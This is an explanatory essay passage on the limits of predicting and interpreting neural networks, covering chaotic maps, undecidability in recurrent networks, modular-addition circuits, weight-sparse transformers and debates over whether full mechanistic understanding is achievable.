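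Unlike a verifier, even a good estimate of this kind gives only an average or a probability over a specified distribution of inputs. It may also be badly wrong if someone designed the model to defeat the estimation method.

### Repeating an exact rule

Many systems feed a model's output back in as its next input. Small errors can then grow with every step, even if we know the rule for one step perfectly. The standard example is the map

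x → 4x(1 − x),

which takes numbers between 0 and 1 to numbers between 0 and 1. If we write x as sin²θ, the next value is 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle, and with it any error in the angle. An error of 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error of an ordinary computer, grows by a factor of 2⁵³ in 53 steps and reaches about 0.9. After that, a forecast from the rounded starting value is no better than a guess.

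A Lipschitz bound becomes useless even sooner. The map's slope reaches 4, so the bound for n steps is 4ⁿ, and the error bound exceeds 1 after 27 steps.

But some predictions hold for any number of steps. If x is between 0 and 1, so is 4x(1 − x), so the value can never leave that range. A property that one step always preserves is called an invariant, and checking that one step preserves it proves that it holds after every step, provided it holds at the start. The safety certificates in the verification competition work this way. Averages can also be predictable. For almost every starting value, the long-run average of this map is ½, although we can't predict the value at step 100 without knowing the start to more than 30 decimal places.

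### Questions that no algorithm can settle

More digits solve the problem for any fixed number of steps, but even exact knowledge of the start and the rule may not be enough to predict what eventually happens. In 1990, Cristopher Moore showed that some simple dynamical systems, such as a particle moving in a suitable three-dimensional landscape, can imitate any computer program. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, so no algorithm can decide for every starting point whether such a system will ever enter a certain region.

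Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent neural networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, have the same power. Their networks have finitely many neurons, fractions as weights, and the clipped ReLU ρ from the third section, which cuts numbers off at 0 and 1. The main trick is to store an unlimited list of zeros and ones in the digits of a single number. We can write it in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for 0 and the digit 3 standing for 1. The list 1, 0 becomes

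q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125.

The network reads the first entry by computing ρ(4q − 2) = ρ(1.25) = 1, and removes it by computing 4q − 3 = 0.25, the code for the remaining list, 0. Two such lists can serve as the memory of any computer, one for everything to the left of the current position and one for everything to the right. Each step uses only weighted sums and clipping, which we can describe exactly. Yet no algorithm can correctly determine, for every such network and starting state, whether a chosen neuron will ever reach 1.

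Many individual networks have invariants that settle the question, so the theorem doesn't make every network unpredictable. It also assumes numbers with unlimited digits, exact arithmetic and a network that can run forever, and no real machine meets these conditions. In the coding above, each list entry takes two binary digits, so a standard number with 53 binary digits has room for only about 26 entries.

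Limited precision can change the long-run behaviour completely. The tent function t from the second section, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, also doubles errors at each step, and most of its exact sequences never settle down. But when a computer starts from any double-precision number between ½ and 1, the sequence reaches 0 within 54 steps and stays there, because each step removes one binary digit from the number.

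### Text written one token at a time

A language model generating text also applies a rule repeatedly, but it is less sensitive to small errors than the map 4x(1 − x) because it picks a discrete token at each step. Suppose the surrounding program always picks the highest-scoring token, and the best score leads the second best by 0.5. Errors below 0.25 in each score can't change the choice, so the text stays the same. If the lead is only 10⁻⁶, a rounding error may change the token, and the text after it can then be completely different.

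Suppose also that the model takes only the last 1,000 tokens as input and has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of that length. If the program never stops, it must eventually return to an earlier context, and from then on it repeats itself. Whether it will ever write a given sentence is therefore decidable, because we could run it until it stops or repeats a context. But this could take up to about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps, which is impractical. If the program can also save notes in unlimited storage and read them back, the number of possible states is no longer finite, and the undecidability results can apply again.

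Most programs choose tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any finite text could appear unless the program excludes unlikely tokens. Without such exclusions, harmful text is always possible, so the useful question is how likely it is to appear within a given number of steps.

An invariant can still give a guarantee for texts of any length. If the program sets one token's probability to zero at every step, that token will never appear, and proving this requires no knowledge of the model. But the word that the token spells could still appear, because the model may be able to spell it with shorter tokens.

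## Judging a claim that a model is fully understood

We can ban a token from a model's output without understanding the model at all. People who claim to understand a model fully usually mean something more ambitious, but not all of them mean the same thing.

### Four things the claim can mean

The claim that a model is fully understood could mean that we have an exact copy of its computation. The weights and the code that runs them are such a copy, so in this sense everyone who downloads a model fully understands it. The claim is therefore only interesting if it means something else.

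"Fully understood" could mean that we have a description shorter than the model that reproduces its computation, including the steps between input and output. We would then have to state how short the description is and how closely it matches the model. For example, the list of connections researchers wrote for a tiny language model was much longer than the model itself.

"Fully understood" could also mean that we can predict what the model does on any input in a stated domain. Running the model already gives us its exact output, so this adds something only if we can make the prediction without running it.

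Finally, we could have a guarantee about one property, such as the proof that model B's output never exceeds 12.

A short description of a model, an ability to predict it and a guarantee about it don't imply each other. People can predict what a pocket calculator will show without knowing anything about its circuits. The network built from a logic puzzle in the first section has a short description, but nobody knows a fast way to find its steepest slope. The proof about model B's maximum doesn't establish anything about its minimum.

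### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm a small transformer learned for modular addition. Clocks use modular addition: three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the hours start again after 12. The transformer was trained to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12. It has one layer, four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 227,000 weights in total.

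The domain is unusually small. An input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 112, so there are only 113² = 12,769 inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. We can run the network on every input, so we don't need an explanation to predict its answers or guarantee its accuracy. The interesting part of their claim is its short description of how the network gets from input to answer.

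According to that description, the network places each number a on a circle, with the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. The attention heads and neurons then combine the coordinates of a and b into those of a + b, using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

The output layer gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

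On a single circle, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answers score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network avoids this by adding the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one circle usually scores much lower on another. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than 2.6.

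Nanda and colleagues tested the description by putting its formulas into the network. A formula with a single frequency fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously damaged performance, but removing other frequencies did no harm. When they replaced the output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

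That last result supports the explanation but also shows it is incomplete, since an exact description would have left the loss unchanged. The five cosines account for 95% of the variance in the output scores. The other 5%, and the 79 neurons that the formulas fitted less well, are also part of the computation. The claim of full understanding is therefore fair for the main algorithm but not for the whole network.

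Every input in a domain this small has already been tested, so further tests have to come from other networks or training runs. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm when they varied the network's depth, the amount of training data and the modulus. The network memorises its training pairs long before it can add the remaining ones, a delay that researchers call grokking. Barez and colleagues describe a later account that explains grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. This account correctly predicted that a network could lose the general solution after learning it.

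### Clocks, pizzas and a dispute about what counts as different

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can add in another way. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock, because it adds angles. In their alternative, the pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle, which gives

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

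The direction of this point depends on a + b, as it should. But the factor in front depends on a − b, and when it is negative the point lands on the opposite side of the circle. The network therefore needs something like an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can compute easily, whereas the clock requires multiplying the two inputs' coordinates. The pizza's score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

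The factor in front becomes zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre of the circle, so their averages don't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Using several circles largely solves this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In one pizza network with 59 numbers, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles gave 91.4%.

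When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in that network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores. The clock formula still explained 75%, although it describes the wrong algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock's formulas explained 81% of the variance in artificial data that followed the pizza algorithm exactly. A fairly high percentage is therefore poor evidence for a mechanism unless someone has also tested the alternatives.

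Later work questioned the distinction itself. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined what the first-layer neurons receive before their ReLU. To a good approximation, each neuron receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ belong to that neuron. We can expand the first term as cos(wa)cos φ − sin(wa)sin φ, and the second in the same way. If φ = ψ for every neuron, the neurons with this frequency can only depend on the sums cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of the average, so the inputs fill a disc, as in the pizza. If the two phases are unrelated, all four sines and cosines matter separately, and the inputs lie on a torus.

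Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within a frequency, as they would for a disc. The clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, supposedly the mark of a pizza network. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. A torus appeared only in networks that received the two numbers' vectors side by side, and even then the disc is just a projection of the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock does not occur naturally in practice.

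This is good evidence that the two kinds of network have nearly the same first layer, but it may not settle the dispute, because they could still use that layer differently afterwards. Zhong and colleagues also measured how little the right answer's score depends on a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.17 for a pizza and 0.85 for a clock. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* all score between 0.976 and 0.990, much closer to the clock than to the pizza.

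According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), studies of modular addition consistently find the numbers arranged in a circle. But researchers dispute which differences between networks matter, even though they have every weight and can check every output.

The explanation also doesn't carry over to a much larger model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by reusing its mechanism for ordinary decimal addition, rather than by going round a circle of 12 months. The mechanism uses 28 neurons whose activity repeats at regular intervals as the sum grows. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) lists the periods as 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and adds that a single label such as "addition" can hide several mechanisms that work together.

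### Language models built to be readable

Modular addition is an easy case because the network does only one thing. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get equally clear explanations of small language models by training them differently. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

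They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 when they froze every other node at its average activity over the training data. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss.

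Gao and colleagues then chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second. We can follow every connection from the input to the answer, so we know exactly how the circuit's parts combine. But the circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network.

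Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether it is nested inside another list. The circuit relies on an attention head that averages over the text, so it measures the share of tokens that are open brackets rather than their number. Among 10 tokens, one open bracket gives 0.1 and two give 0.2. Two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so a long nested list should look like a flat one.

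Gao and colleagues used their explanation to predict that the model would leave out the second bracket in long lists, and the complete model did. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These tests are much stronger evidence than a readable diagram, because the explanation correctly predicted surprising behaviour on inputs outside the original task.

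In a post about the paper, OpenAI's researchers describe their circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". Each circuit applies to every example of a task, whereas an attribution graph applies to one prompt. But the circuit still applies only to that task. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without examples of its task.

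Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call it infeasible to fully interpret the most advanced models this way, or to train interpretable replacements for them. They have also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between their activations, but they describe those results as preliminary.

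### Whether the circuits are the model's own

Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But Drori found that the circuit search can assemble circuits the model does not use. In one test, the next word had to be "is" if the sentence was about a boy and "when" if it was about a girl. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The equivalent task with "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes.

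In another task, the sentence "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" should continue with "him". Drori ran the search only on sentences that named one boy and one girl. A circuit can get those sentences right either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the second name. But many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that relied on the second name, and these nearly always failed when both names had the same gender.

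Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. How the unused nodes are handled may also matter, since Drori set them to zero and Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. One reader proposed a harder test, in which an adversary switches off whichever combination of unused nodes does the most damage. The problem may extend beyond sparse models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that transcoders, the tools behind attribution graphs, can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that produces the same behaviour.

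In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when a single weight matters across the model's whole training distribution, rather than on chosen tasks. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "after an opening quotation mark". The rule could cover at most half of the text.

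To test a rule, they restored the removed weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. For example, if removing the weight raised the loss by 0.004, restoring it where the rule applied had to undo at least 0.003 of that increase, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 0.001. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably, on ten new pieces of text |
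|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Nearly all the dense models' apparent successes disappeared on new text, as the last column shows, so this test is essential. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Even with a rule for every weight, we could still miss what the weights do together, as with model B's three ramps.

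### Whether full understanding is a sensible goal

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from 2025, Leo Gao argues that understanding why a safety method works makes it more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give warning before it fails. He compares working without that understanding to changing settings at random until broken software runs. He also thinks progress is measurable. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained over two dozen whole attention heads, while sparse models can do a task of similar complexity with about six attention channels and neurons. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised. Gao sees this as room for improvement and suggests aiming first for a fully interpretable GPT-1, a small language model from 2018.

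One reader of the essay replied that people can't fully understand AI systems because the systems contain far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Unlimited time for one question doesn't help, since a perfect answer has to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that would change the answer. Showing that model B has no second spike is difficult for the same reason. Defenders can answer that an explanation doesn't have to be perfect to be much more reliable than testing alone. The reader used to find that more convincing, but now points out that networks often compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes even imperfect explanations hard to test.

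Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that mechanistic interpretability makes sense as a goal for complex systems. Meteorologists, for example, don't predict the weather by tracking molecules. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and they think it unlikely that a paragraph could explain them. An explanation that short would have to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They add that a decade of promising methods has produced almost no lasting results. In one case, researchers spent months finding the neurons for a single task in a model with 70 billion weights, and the explanation worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

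Their point about rare cases is strong, as model B's spike shows. But the argument from size only rules out a short account of everything the model does. One property can still have a short, exact account, such as the proof that repeated steps of 4x(1 − x) never leave the range from 0 to 1. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which finds and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons, and they report that it can make models more honest and harder to attack. Anyone who uses it still has to show that its effects carry over to untested inputs.

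Some researchers would rather explain limited domains exactly than summarise a whole model. They would prove, for example, that one part of a model can't activate a certain feature on any input from a precisely defined set, and then collect such results. A failed proof may produce a counterexample that shows what went wrong. The main objection is that many important domains, such as all requests for dangerous advice, are hard to define precisely. Supporters can reply that an exact result about a narrow domain at least has clear limits.

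Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study, now argues that researchers should be more pragmatic by working on real models, judging methods by measurable results and accepting partial understanding. His employer, Google DeepMind, took this approach in 2025 when it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after disappointing results. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Supporters of the more ambitious approach worry that a useful warning signal may stop working once developers train models against it, and that nobody will know why without a deeper understanding. Pragmatists reply that people have to make decisions about today's models with whatever evidence they can get.

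For today's largest models, the evidence favours the sceptics. Even in small models designed to be readable, which take a lot of resources to build, most nonzero weights have no reliable description. This doesn't show that full understanding is impossible, and Gao is right that researchers can measure their progress towards it, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim do.

### What two AI companies claim

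In their research papers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the largest models, make much narrower claims than "fully understood."

| Work | What the researchers claim | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse circuits (2025) | They can fully understand some circuits | One two-way choice at a time, in small models of Python code |
| Anthropic's attribution graphs (2025) | They can partly explain how a model reached an answer | One prompt per graph |
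| Anthropic's study of line breaks (2025) | They can explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku judges when a line is full | Prose with line widths up to 150 characters |
| Anthropic's Jacobian lens (2026) | They can find some of the concepts that affect a model's answers | The prompts they tested, with no claim to find every concept |

OpenAI repeats its claim in the ICML conference version, writing that the circuits "often" contain natural concepts. None of these papers fully explains a commercial model or guarantees what one will do on every input, so it helps to check whether "understand" in a company's announcement refers to a circuit, a behaviour or the whole model.

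### What a sound claim must state

Anyone who claims to understand a model fully should state:

- whether they can reproduce its internal steps, predict its outputs without running it, or prove something about it
- which weights the claim covers, and whether it includes the program around the model
- the domain, precisely enough for others to check whether an input belongs to it
- the largest error on that domain as well as the average, or that nobody knows the largest
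- how the explanations of the parts combine, and what happened to the rest of the network during the tests
- which predictions they made before testing, and how the new inputs differed from those they had studied
- which weights, neurons or inputs they still can't explain
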